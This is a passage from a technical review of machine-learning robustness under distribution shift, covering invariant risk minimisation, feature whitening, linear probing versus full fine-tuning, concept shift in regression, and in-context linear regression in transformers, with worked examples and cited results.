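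### Training on several environments

If training data come from several sources, or environments, a spurious relation may vary between them. Two environments can be enough to remove the spurious feature from the fit. If s = 3x in one and s = 2x in the other, an exact fit of the form y = ax + bs needs both a + 3b = 1 and a + 2b = 1. This forces b = 0, so ordinary least squares on the pooled data finds y = x.

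Pooling fails when s contains information about the noise in the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which x₁ has variance σ², the label is x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and x₂ is the label plus noise of variance 1. The least-squares coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on x₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on x₂. They are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. Even with unlimited data, least squares would put most of the weight on x₂, whose relation to the label may change. Regression on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments.

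Invariant risk minimisation tries to find stable relations between features and label by learning a representation of the inputs for which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a scalar fixed at 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's error with respect to that scalar. The penalty is positive if rescaling the output would lower the error in some environment.

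Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on MNIST digits coloured red or green. They labelled each digit by whether it was below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Invariant risk minimisation gave 70.8% and 66.9%, not far from the 75% that the best classifier ignoring colour could reach.

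Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study how many environments invariant risk minimization needs. Their model assumes unlimited data from each environment. The core features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the means of d_e environmental features change. For linear models, the method needs more than d_e environments to reliably find the best predictor based on core features alone. With d_e or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the invariance condition and has lower training error.

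For example, two environmental features might have variance 1 and class means of ±(2, 1) in one training environment and ±(1, 2) in the other. Their sum divided by √2 has class means of about ±2.12 in both, so it looks invariant. It classifies 98% of examples correctly, compared with 84% for a core feature with class means of ±1 and variance 1. In a new environment with class means of ∓(2, 1), the sum classifies only 2% correctly. A third training environment with class means of ±(1, 1) would show that the sum is not invariant, because its class means would be different there.

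Arjovsky and colleagues had given about p − r + p/r as a sufficient number of environments for a representation of rank r, which is five for these three features with r = 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues need three and prove that two can fail. Photographs may have hundreds of environmental features, which would make either requirement hard to meet. The coloured digits may have been an easy case, since colour is a single feature and there were two training environments.

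The result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments far from those seen. The method's penalty on this predictor is so small that it would hardly reveal the problem. This proves that bad solutions exist, though not that gradient descent finds them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that a practical form of the method can fail even when two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictor, because the condition it enforces is weaker than true invariance.

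### Whitening the features of trained networks

If a linear fit relies on spurious features because they lie in high-variance directions, then whitening the features, which gives all directions equal variance, should reduce that reliance. An L2 penalty normally shrinks the fit least along high-variance directions, and whitening removes this difference. The method requires neither group labels nor several environments. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tested it by whitening the final features of fine-tuned networks and fitting a linear classifier to them.

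They also calculate how whitening affects a classifier with one core input, one spurious input and more noise inputs than samples. When the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of training examples and both inputs have a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the core coefficient tends to 0.97 and the spurious input contributes only about 0.02, whatever that input's scale. Least squares on the core and spurious inputs gives the same values with unlimited data. Whitening cannot help when s = 3x exactly, because the data vary in only one direction and the fit remains 0.1x + 0.3s.

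On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the spurious feature. Whitening did move the MultiNLI classifier towards weaker directions, so it probably didn't help because negation isn't a strong direction in those features. Rescaling each feature to unit variance, without removing correlations, would cut s's share from 90% to 50% in the two-input example, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points. The scale of individual features is therefore a poor guide when they are correlated.

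*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives simplicity bias for whole networks in the kernel regime by assuming that separate subnetworks process the core and spurious features. This assumption fits a linear regression with a separate coefficient for each feature better than it fits a real network, where the same weights usually process both.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as training data grow, once the better predictions justify the added complexity. In its experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks followed the predicted order. The random-feature formula predicts a similar shift, since the penalty φω shrinks as n grows. However, the formula describes weight moving gradually between fixed features, whereas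 the paper describes transitions between qualitatively different ones.

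## Fine-tuning in a two-layer linear network

To adapt a pretrained network, one already trained on a large general dataset, to a new task, a developer usually attaches a new output layer, called the head. The developer can then train only the head and freeze the layers below it, which is called linear probing, or train every layer, which is called full fine-tuning. With squared error, linear probing is linear regression on fixed features, so the earlier formulas apply. They don't apply to full fine-tuning, because the features change while the head is being trained.

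The smallest model in which pretrained features can change is a two-layer linear network,

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where the k × p matrix B turns p inputs into k features and v holds the weights of the head. The network can only represent linear functions of x, with coefficients Bᵀv. But a one-layer model has no features separate from its coefficients, whereas here pretraining can supply B and leave v to be learned. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, use this model to explain why full fine-tuning can beat linear probing on the distribution of the fine-tuning data and lose to it after a shift.

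### An example with two inputs

Let the true relation be y = x₁ + x₂, and let the network predict v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found the right feature, b = (1, 1), and the head starts at v = 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ is always zero. Linear probing raises v to 1, which gives both inputs the correct coefficient.

For full fine-tuning, consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If r = 1 − vb₁ is the remaining error in the coefficient of x₁, the weights move at the rates

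dv/dt = b₁r, db₁/dt = vr, db₂/dt = 0.

The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ never varies. Multiplying the first rate by v gives the same result as multiplying the second by b₁, so v² and b₁² grow equally fast, and v² − b₁² stays at −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272.

The fine-tuned network therefore predicts x₁ + 0.786x₂. It fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but its excess risk is 0.046 times the test variance of x₂. Part of the fit came from increasing b₁, while b₂ did not increase, so the head, v, stopped growing before the coefficient of x₂ reached 1. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. Stopping early would increase the excess risk, because v rises steadily during fine-tuning and the coefficient of x₂ is further from 1 at earlier steps. Pretraining still helps a lot, because the minimum-norm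 fit to the raw inputs would give x₂ a coefficient of zero and an excess risk equal to the test variance of x₂.

The final coefficient of x₂ depends on where the head starts. It is 0.83 from v = 0.5 and 1.82 from v = 2. It also depends on the scale of the features. With b = (3, 3), the head only needs to reach about a third, so b₁ barely changes and the coefficient ends at 0.994.

*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of conserved quantity for a network that predicts the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ. Gradient flow preserves uᵢ² − vᵢ² for each input. The inputs in that network don't share weights, so an input that doesn't vary in the fine-tuning data keeps its pretrained coefficient. The distortion in the example arises because x₁ and x₂ share a head.

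### The lower bound

In the general network, the gradient of the training loss with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − y)ᵀX.

Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of these inputs, the features Bu never change.

The proof by Kumar and colleagues relies on a conflict between predicting well in the unseen directions and predicting well in the seen ones. The features in the unseen directions are still the pretrained ones, so to predict well there, the head must get close to the ideal head v*. A random or zero head starts far from v*, and a conservation law like the one in the example ties changes in the head to changes in the features. Moving the head that far therefore also changes the features in the seen directions, which causes errors there.

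Suppose the true coefficients are β = B*ᵀv*, and the rows of B* and of the pretrained B₀ are orthonormal. Then at every moment of fine-tuning,

√(excess risk) ≥ √s_min · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖β‖)/(1 + ‖β‖)² − ε ].

In this bound, s_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the test covariance Σ₀, and ε is the distance between the pretrained and ideal features after the best rotation. The term φ measures the error of the initial head v₀, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|. The angle θ is the largest principal angle between the space the pretrained features span and the directions orthogonal to the fine-tuning data. If some combination of the features lies within the span of those data, cos θ is zero.

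The theorem assumes squared error, gradient flow and test inputs that vary in every direction. The fine-tuning data must span fewer than p − k dimensions. To apply it to the example, scale b to unit length and add a third input that has no effect on the label and doesn't vary in fine-tuning. With test variances of 1, the bound says the excess risk is at least 0.059, and gradient flow ends at 0.14. (The smaller features make the distortion worse than before.)

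The bound is uninformative once the pretrained features are poor enough. In this example, that happens when ε exceeds 0.24. With 100 features and all else equal, the factor 1/√k would make this limit ten times smaller. Kumar and colleagues explain that ε has a minus sign because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning can cancel. They think such cancellation is very unlikely, but have not proved it. They prove that, under mild conditions on the angles, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning as ε goes to zero.

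### Imperfect features, and probing first

If the pretrained features are imperfect, linear probing may not be able to fit even the fine-tuning data. We can illustrate this by adding a third relevant input to the original example, so that y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The fine-tuning data vary in x₁ and x₃, with variance 1 in each, while the test inputs in the table have variance 1 in all three directions. Pretraining learned b₁ = b₂ = 1 correctly, but b₃ may be wrong. As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose running linear probing first and starting full fine-tuning from the resulting head.

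| pretrained b₃ | probing, in-distribution | probing, after shift | fine-tuning, after shift | probing first, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning has no in-distribution error in any row, with or without probing first. The middle row shows the trade-off that Kumar and colleagues describe, and probing first avoids it. In the last row the features are so poor that plain fine-tuning does best by a wide margin, though its error of 0.002 is partly luck, since the head happens to end near 1.

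Kumar and colleagues prove a result for probing before fine-tuning only when the features are perfect. This case is nearly trivial because the probe already fits everything, so fine-tuning changes nothing. They could not derive an upper bound for imperfect features.

Another option is to train the lower layers more slowly than the head. In the two-input example, setting the learning rate for b₁ to one-tenth of that for v brings the coefficient of x₂ to 0.957. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses training at two speeds when the new task needs a feature that pretraining did not provide. Probing first does not reach zero test error in that setting. The output weights of the old features have to compensate for the missing one, and they reach their correct values only at the end of training. In the one direct comparison Kumar and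 colleagues mention, on a set of animal photographs, probing first did better than using a higher learning rate for the head.

### Ten shifts in image data

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten distribution shifts, with convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Most of the pretraining was either on unlabelled images (a method called MoCo) or on images with captions (CLIP). Fine-tuning had an average in-distribution accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 82.9% for linear probing. After the shift, it averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Probing first gave 85.7% and 68.9%, the best average on both. These are the accuracies after six of the shifts:

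| shift | fine-tuning | probing | probing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to its near-replica CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another photo collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17, new kinds of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30, new kinds of the same objects | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| DomainNet, sketches to other kinds of image | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
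| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

The other four shifts start from ImageNet. Fine-tuning did slightly better than linear probing on ImageNet-V2 and worse on the other three. So linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifts, all except the two where the test data closely replicate the fine-tuning distribution.

However, the average gap of seven points comes mostly from DomainNet and two of the ImageNet shifts, which contribute about 60 of the 69 points summed over the ten shifts. On DomainNet, linear probing was also more accurate in-distribution (89.4% to 84.5%), so that result does not show the predicted trade-off. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training set was fairly small, at about 20,000 images.

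Kumar and colleagues also ran further checks on the mechanism. When they chose the stopping time and learning rate using the shifted test data, fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. This agrees with the theorem, which holds throughout training. When they replaced the pretrained network with an older one that had weaker features, the result on Living-17 reversed, and fine-tuning scored 71% after the shift while linear probing scored 66%.

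The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The order is as predicted, but the linear theory has features in unseen directions not moving at all. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives a formula that helps to explain the small difference. In the kernel regime, one training step changes the features of an input x by

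η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀδᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, V₀ the starting head, δᵢ the prediction error on training example i, and K a kernel that measures how strongly a step on xᵢ affects the features at x. In the two-layer linear network, K is the inner product of x and xᵢ, which is zero for orthogonal inputs. In a deep network it need not be zero for any pair of images. The formula also contains the prediction errors, which probing makes smaller before fine-tuning begins. In the experiment, probing first cut the movement of the features to about 0.001.

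### Fine-tuning on data from the test distribution

So far the fine-tuning data have not come from the test distribution. If some labelled data from the test distribution are available, one can pretrain on the training distribution and fine-tune on those data. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) analyses this approach for plain linear regression. Both stages use stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each sample, and the true coefficients are the same in both distributions. The model has only one layer, so it has no learned features that fine-tuning could distort.

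They ask how many training-distribution samples, M, can replace N samples from the test distribution. For a large class of problems, M of order N² is enough, up to logarithmic factors. This requires that the covariances share eigenvectors, the noise is not too small relative to the signal, and the strongest test directions are also strong in training. The N² guarantee is for problems with very many inputs. The taxi company, with two inputs, needed only 50 quiet-night trips for each airport trip. Fine-tuning on a few test samples relaxes the condition on the directions, because the model can learn the strongest test directions from those samples.

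In one constructed example, two inputs have a true coefficient of 1. The first has variance ε² in training, where ε is small, and variance 1 at test. The second has variance 1 in training and √ε at test. There are also about 2/√ε irrelevant inputs, which don't vary in training but each have variance √ε at test. The target is an excess risk below ε.

- Test samples alone: at least of order ε^(−1.5), because label noise enters through all the weak inputs.
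- Training samples alone: at least of order ε^(−2), because the first input hardly varies.
- Pretraining and fine-tuning together: about 1/ε of each, times logarithms.

Pretraining learns the second coefficient. Fine-tuning with a step size proportional to ε then learns the first without changing the others much. But the logarithms are not negligible, and if every constant is set to 1, pretraining and fine-tuning together need fewer samples in total than test data alone only when ε is below about 10⁻⁴.

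In simulations with 200 inputs, Wu and colleagues reversed the order of the top 5, 10 or 20 training variances to make the training and test covariances less alike. With 5 reversed, pretraining alone matched training on test data. With 10, pretraining alone fell short, but a little fine-tuning closed the gap. With 20, fine-tuning needed almost as many test samples as training from scratch.

### Larger pretrained models

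Some of the clearest recent support for linear probing comes from medical imaging. *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models* (2025) compares linear probing with fine-tuning for classifying brain tumours, using UNI, a network pretrained on tissue images. On an external dataset, linear probing had significantly higher recall averaged over tumour types. For one group of astrocytomas, recall was 0.59 with linear probing and 0.34 with fine-tuning. A review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), notes that the two methods had performed similarly on local data. In *Beyond Classification* (2026), which covers the detection of dividing cells, a fully trained network did better than a frozen pathology model on the original data, but the frozen model had the best score on outside data. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two networks also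 differ in architecture and pretraining.

Whether fine-tuning does better than a frozen probe can depend on the pretrained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) tested models of brain recordings and found that fine-tuning did worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, while CBraMod gained in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to the mechanism of Kumar and colleagues, but it did not try probing before fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether the new head was responsible.

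Kumar and colleagues expected the advantage of linear probing after a shift to grow as pretraining improved. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence on this from vision models fine-tuned on one of eight ImageNet variants and tested on the other seven. For a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, average accuracy on the other variants rose by 1.3 points with full fine-tuning, 0.7 with linear probing and 2.3 with linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning greatly reduced this accuracy for models first trained on the largest sets of captioned images, and linear probing worked best for the LAION-2B models.

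This fits the expectation, but a random head cannot have caused the loss, because every model in the main experiments already had a trained ImageNet classifier as its head. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) suggests another cause, also derived in two-layer linear networks. Longer pretraining makes the model more sensitive to changes in its weights, and beyond some point, more pretraining leaves the fine-tuned model worse at the pretraining task. Adding a penalty to the fine-tuning objective can prevent this, but the model may then adapt less well to the new task.

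Learning rates complicate many of these comparisons. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) uses 80 runs to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights. At matched learning rates, LoRA generally kept much more of the model's ability to classify images from a dataset it was not fine-tuned on, but the choice of learning rate substantially changed the comparison.

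Freezing or preserving features is not always best either. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that probes on the last layers of a vision transformer do worse than probes on intermediate layers when the new data differ a lot from the pretraining data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that methods that keep the weights, features or outputs near their pretrained values do not improve robustness for every architecture.

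The most direct challenge comes from robotics. Many systems for robots and self-driving cars attach a new, randomly initialised network, the action expert, to a pretrained vision-language model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that gradients from this expert can harm the pretrained model, and proposes blocking them and training the pretrained model to predict actions itself. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied these two choices separately. When the pretrained model also learned to predict actions, blocking the gradients made little difference to the error of predicted driving paths. Without that training, letting the gradients through reduced the error by 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on out-of-distribution ones. In a driving simulator, letting the gradients through increased progress along the route by about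 17% with action prediction and 40% without.

The pretrained model in these experiments kept training on questions about images, which may have protected its features from distortion. It had also never learned to control a vehicle, so its features may have been a poor fit for the task. Full fine-tuning also does better in the two-layer linear network when the pretrained features fit the task poorly, as in the example with b₃ = 0.5.

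## When the rule itself changes, in regression and in transformers

Most of the shifts so far changed the inputs and left the true coefficients unchanged. Under concept shift, the coefficients change from β in training to β₀ at test. More training data bring the fit closer to β, which can move it further from β₀.

### How more data can raise the error

Suppose the taxi company cuts all its rates to a quarter of their old values, so that β₀ = 0.25β, but keeps a model trained on the old fares. Assume uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, no label noise and no ridge penalty. With at least as many samples as inputs, least squares recovers β exactly, and the model's error on the new fares is 0.75²|β|², or about 0.56|β|².

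With fewer samples than inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs. The squared length of this projection is |β|²/φ on average, and so is its inner product with β. For β₀ = cβ, the expected error is therefore

E|β̂ − cβ|² = |β|² · (c² + (1 − 2c)/φ).

The table gives this error in units of |β|².

| test coefficients | φ = 4 | φ = 2 | φ = 1 or less |
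|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25β | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.5β | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75β | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| β (no shift) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the top row, having less data helps because it shrinks the estimate, and smaller coefficients fit the new rates better. Always predicting zero would do even better, with an error of 0.06. At c = 0.5 the amount of data makes no difference, and above that value more data helps as usual.

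For any new coefficients β₀, the same calculation gives |β₀|² + (|β|² − 2βᵀβ₀)/φ. More data hurt exactly when βᵀβ₀ is less than |β|²/2, that is, when β₀ is closer to zero than to β. If the coefficient vector rotates without changing length, more data hurt once the angle exceeds 60 degrees.

### The same boundary for tuned ridge regression

With label noise, double descent can also make extra data harmful. To rule this out, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analyse ridge regression with the best in-distribution penalty, λ = φ/SNR. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, they find the same boundary, βᵀβ₀ = |β|²/2, at every noise level.

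At this penalty the error simplifies to |β₀|² + k(|β|² − 2βᵀβ₀), where k is the share of β that the average fit retains. As the sample grows, k rises from 0 to 1. Noise slows the rise but doesn't affect the sign of the term in brackets.

Patil and colleagues' theorem that more data never hurt a well-tuned fit doesn't apply here, because it assumes the penalty is tuned on the test distribution. With unlimited data and β₀ = 0.25β, a penalty of λ = 3 shrinks every coefficient to a quarter and eliminates the error. The harm comes from tuning the penalty on data that follow the old rule, and validation on such data doesn't reveal it.

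### Which features gain or lose from more data

When the inputs have different variances, the error can fall and then rise with more data, or rise and then fall. Suppose the signal has no preferred direction and the true coefficient along direction j changes from β_j to c_jβ_j. With the penalty that is best in-distribution, the direction adds on average

s_jβ_j² · (c_j² + k_j(1 − 2c_j)),

where s_j is its variance and k_j the share that the fit retains. A direction whose coefficient falls below half its old value adds more error as k_j grows. Strong directions reach a high k_j with few samples, and weak ones need many.

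For example, let some inputs have variance 1 and ten times as many have variance 0.1, so that each group carries half the signal. Set the noise variance equal to the signal variance, and measure the error relative to the signal variance in training.

| coefficients that vanish at test | no data | 0.86 samples per input | unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| those of the weak inputs | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
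| those of the strong inputs | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the model first learns the strong inputs, which still predict the label, and only later the weak ones, which no longer do. In the bottom row, the strong inputs are the useless ones, and the model still learns them first. Nguyen and colleagues find both patterns in a similar two-group model and note that they are relevant to principal component regression, which drops the weak inputs. With unlimited data, dropping the weak inputs would bring the error to 0 in the top row and raise it to 1 in the bottom row.

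Nguyen and colleagues also trained logistic regression on 10,000 to 60,000 images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They split the test images into principal components and shuffled the low-variance components between images. This kept the variance of each shuffled component but removed its relation to the label. When only a small fraction of the components remained intact, models trained on more images had lower test accuracy. Logistic regression is a linear model, so the experiment extends the result to classification but not to networks that learn features.

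### Linear regression inside a prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Linear regression has a formula for the best possible prediction, which nobody knows for natural language. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on regression problems.

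Each prompt has its own random coefficient vector β with 20 entries. The prompt lists inputs x₁, x₂, … with their labels βᵀx₁, βᵀx₂, … and ends with a query input, whose label the model must predict. Both β and the inputs have independent standard normal entries. The model had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on 32 million such prompts.

Least squares on the examples in the prompt is the optimal method here, and its error is zero with 20 or more examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. It cannot have achieved this by recalling coefficients from training, because even the best match among the 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2.

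The examples in the prompt now serve as the training set, and the query as the test input. The distribution can shift between the examples and the query, as in ordinary regression, or between the prompts used to train the transformer and those it is tested on. Garg and colleagues tested both kinds of shift with 40 examples per prompt.

| change to the prompt | error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0006 |
| inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
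| each input coordinate has a fixed sign in the examples but not in the query | 0.004 |
| coefficients doubled | 0.0016 |
| coefficients tripled | 0.028 |
| inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| inputs tripled | 0.58 |
| inputs reduced to a third | 0.30 |

The model predicted a value near zero for a query perpendicular to every example, as the minimum-norm interpolator does. With noisy labels, its error showed a double-descent peak near 20 examples. Rescaling the inputs hurt its predictions much more than rescaling the coefficients, although neither harms least squares.

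Larger transformers mostly had lower error on shifted prompts, even where their error on ordinary prompts was only slightly lower. The random-feature theory does not predict this, because in that theory size helps under shift only by raising in-distribution accuracy.

### Why input shifts do the most damage

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, explain the weakness with a model that they can solve exactly. It is a single layer of linear attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining the items in a prompt, without its usual nonlinearity. They train it by gradient flow on unlimited noiseless prompts of n examples, whose inputs have covariance Σ. From a suitable starting point, training converges to the best possible parameters, and on a new prompt of m examples with query x the model predicts

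xᵀΓ⁻¹ · (1/m)Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/n)Σ + (tr(Σ)/n) · I.

Least squares has the same form, except that it replaces Γ with the covariance of the inputs in the prompt itself. The trained layer instead stores the covariance of its training prompts in its parameters and takes only the average of yᵢxᵢ from the new prompt. For long prompts, this determines how it responds to each kind of shift:

- Task shift: the average approaches Σβ for any β, so the prediction approaches xᵀβ, even with coefficients unlike those in training. If the labels are noisy or nonlinear, the layer approaches the best linear predictor.
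- Query shift: the estimate of β doesn't depend on the query, so the query can come from any distribution.
- Input shift: if the examples have covariance Σ₀, the prediction approaches xᵀΣ⁻¹Σ₀β, which is wrong unless Σ₀ = Σ.

Doubling all the inputs quadruples Σ₀, so the layer predicts four times the correct value. Its squared error is nine times that of always predicting zero. The matrix Σ⁻¹Σ₀ also appears in the trace formula for least squares, where it multiplies the variance, so more data can compensate. In the layer, it causes a bias that remains however long the prompt is.

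The length of the training prompts also biases the layer's predictions. With 20 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and 40 examples per training prompt, Γ is 1.525 times the identity. Even with unlimited examples in the prompt, the layer's prediction is then only 66% of the correct value.

Training on prompts with many different covariances does not solve the problem for this model, because one stored matrix cannot suit all of them. If the variance along each direction follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the layer's average prediction for long prompts is a third of the correct value. A deeper network can adapt more. Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer on inputs of equal variance, and it handled prompts of varied covariance unless the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on varied covariances improved its results on the larger variances, but it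 still fell short of least squares at the largest scale.

### Directions missing from training

A harder test leaves out part of the input space during training. For *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space. Its error rose steeply on prompts with inputs from the other ten dimensions or from the full space, while least squares fitted to the same prompts still worked. Garg and colleagues had not found this failure because they trained on the full space and tested on a subspace.

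As in fine-tuning, part of the explanation is that the network's first layer gets no gradient in directions the training inputs never cover, so its weights there stay near their random starting values. But Hill and colleagues found almost the same failure when they used inputs in every direction and restricted the coefficients β to the subspace instead. The transformer could then lower its training error by predicting as if β always lies in the subspace, which is no longer true at test time.

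Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers don't implement least squares or similar regression rules. Part of their evidence is that transformers' in-distribution errors are several orders of magnitude larger than those of least squares once a prompt has enough examples. That gap alone is weak evidence, since a finite network could approximate least squares and still leave a small error. The failures on unseen directions are more convincing. But training on a wider range of input sizes, by multiplying inputs by 1, 2 or 3, made a transformer much less sensitive to scale.

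The network's activations may also show when a prompt is unfamiliar. On prompts from the training subspace, they varied mainly along the same two directions. About 94% of these prompts passed a simple statistical test for this pattern, compared with 19% of prompts from the orthogonal subspace.

### When a longer prompt makes predictions worse

Concept shift can also happen within a prompt, if the examples follow one rule and the correct answer to the query follows another. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with transformers trained on about a million regression tasks with 32 inputs each. When the query's coefficients were close to those of the examples, longer prompts lowered the error. When they differed enough, longer prompts raised it, and the errors were close to those the theory predicts for tuned ridge regression.

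This agreement adds little evidence beyond the match on ordinary prompts. The shift changes only the answers used for scoring. The examples and the query stay the same, so the transformer makes the same predictions, and any model that matches tuned ridge regression on ordinary prompts would match it here too. A prompt full of outdated examples is still a real risk in practice.

The experiments with unequal input variances are more informative, because their results depend on what the transformer learned in training. One group of inputs had ten times the variance of the other, and only the coefficients of the higher-variance group shrank at test. Transformers trained on inputs of equal variance had an error peak at intermediate prompt lengths, larger than ridge theory predicts. Those trained on inputs with the two variances behaved like ridge regression on whitened inputs, which learns both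 groups at the same rate. This removes the peak, because the group whose coefficients stay the same then offsets the group whose coefficients shrink.

### How varied the training tasks must be

A transformer that sees only a few coefficient vectors in training can do well by memorising them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training vectors, using problems with eight inputs and noisy labels. They compared the transformer with a memorising estimator and with ridge regression. The memorising estimator averages the training vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples in the prompt, and is optimal on the training tasks. Ridge regression is optimal when β is drawn from a Gaussian distribution rather than from the training set.

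With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Further training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising estimator below a threshold of between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), and more like ridge regression above it. So above the threshold, the transformer handled new tasks well because it did not fully minimise its training loss.

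When the number of inputs doubled from 8 to 16, and again to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Greater width or depth raised it for small models, which had more capacity to memorise as they grew. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same transition from memorising to generalising across many experimental conditions, in linear regression and in a task that involves drawing balls from urns.

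The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number, because a million similar tasks may leave most of the space unexplored. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew the training task vectors from ten-dimensional unit vectors within a chosen angle of a central direction. Up to an angle of about 120 degrees, the transformer did well only on tasks inside this region. At larger angles, it did about equally well on every task, including those opposite the central direction. With label noise of variance 0.25, the transition moved to about 135 degrees.

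Goddard and colleagues correctly describe this as optimal performance from incomplete data, but the data were nearly complete. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of the centre of the training region, and more than 99% lie within 135 degrees. Still, when the training region extends to 120 degrees, the task opposite the centre is 60 degrees from the nearest training task. An estimator that assumed β lay in the training region would have an error of at least 1 there, no better than always predicting zero, whereas the transformer's error was close to zero.

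More recent theory measures diversity by the subspaces that the tasks cover. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, model the training tasks as a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians and count the directions that their subspaces do not share. For linear attention, more such directions improve generalisation and shorten the early plateau in the training loss. The analysis also offers an explanation of why in-context learning appears to work out of distribution. The importance of coverage fits the failures that Hill and colleagues observed, since their training coefficients or inputs came from only half of the space.

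### What the regression task leaves out of language models

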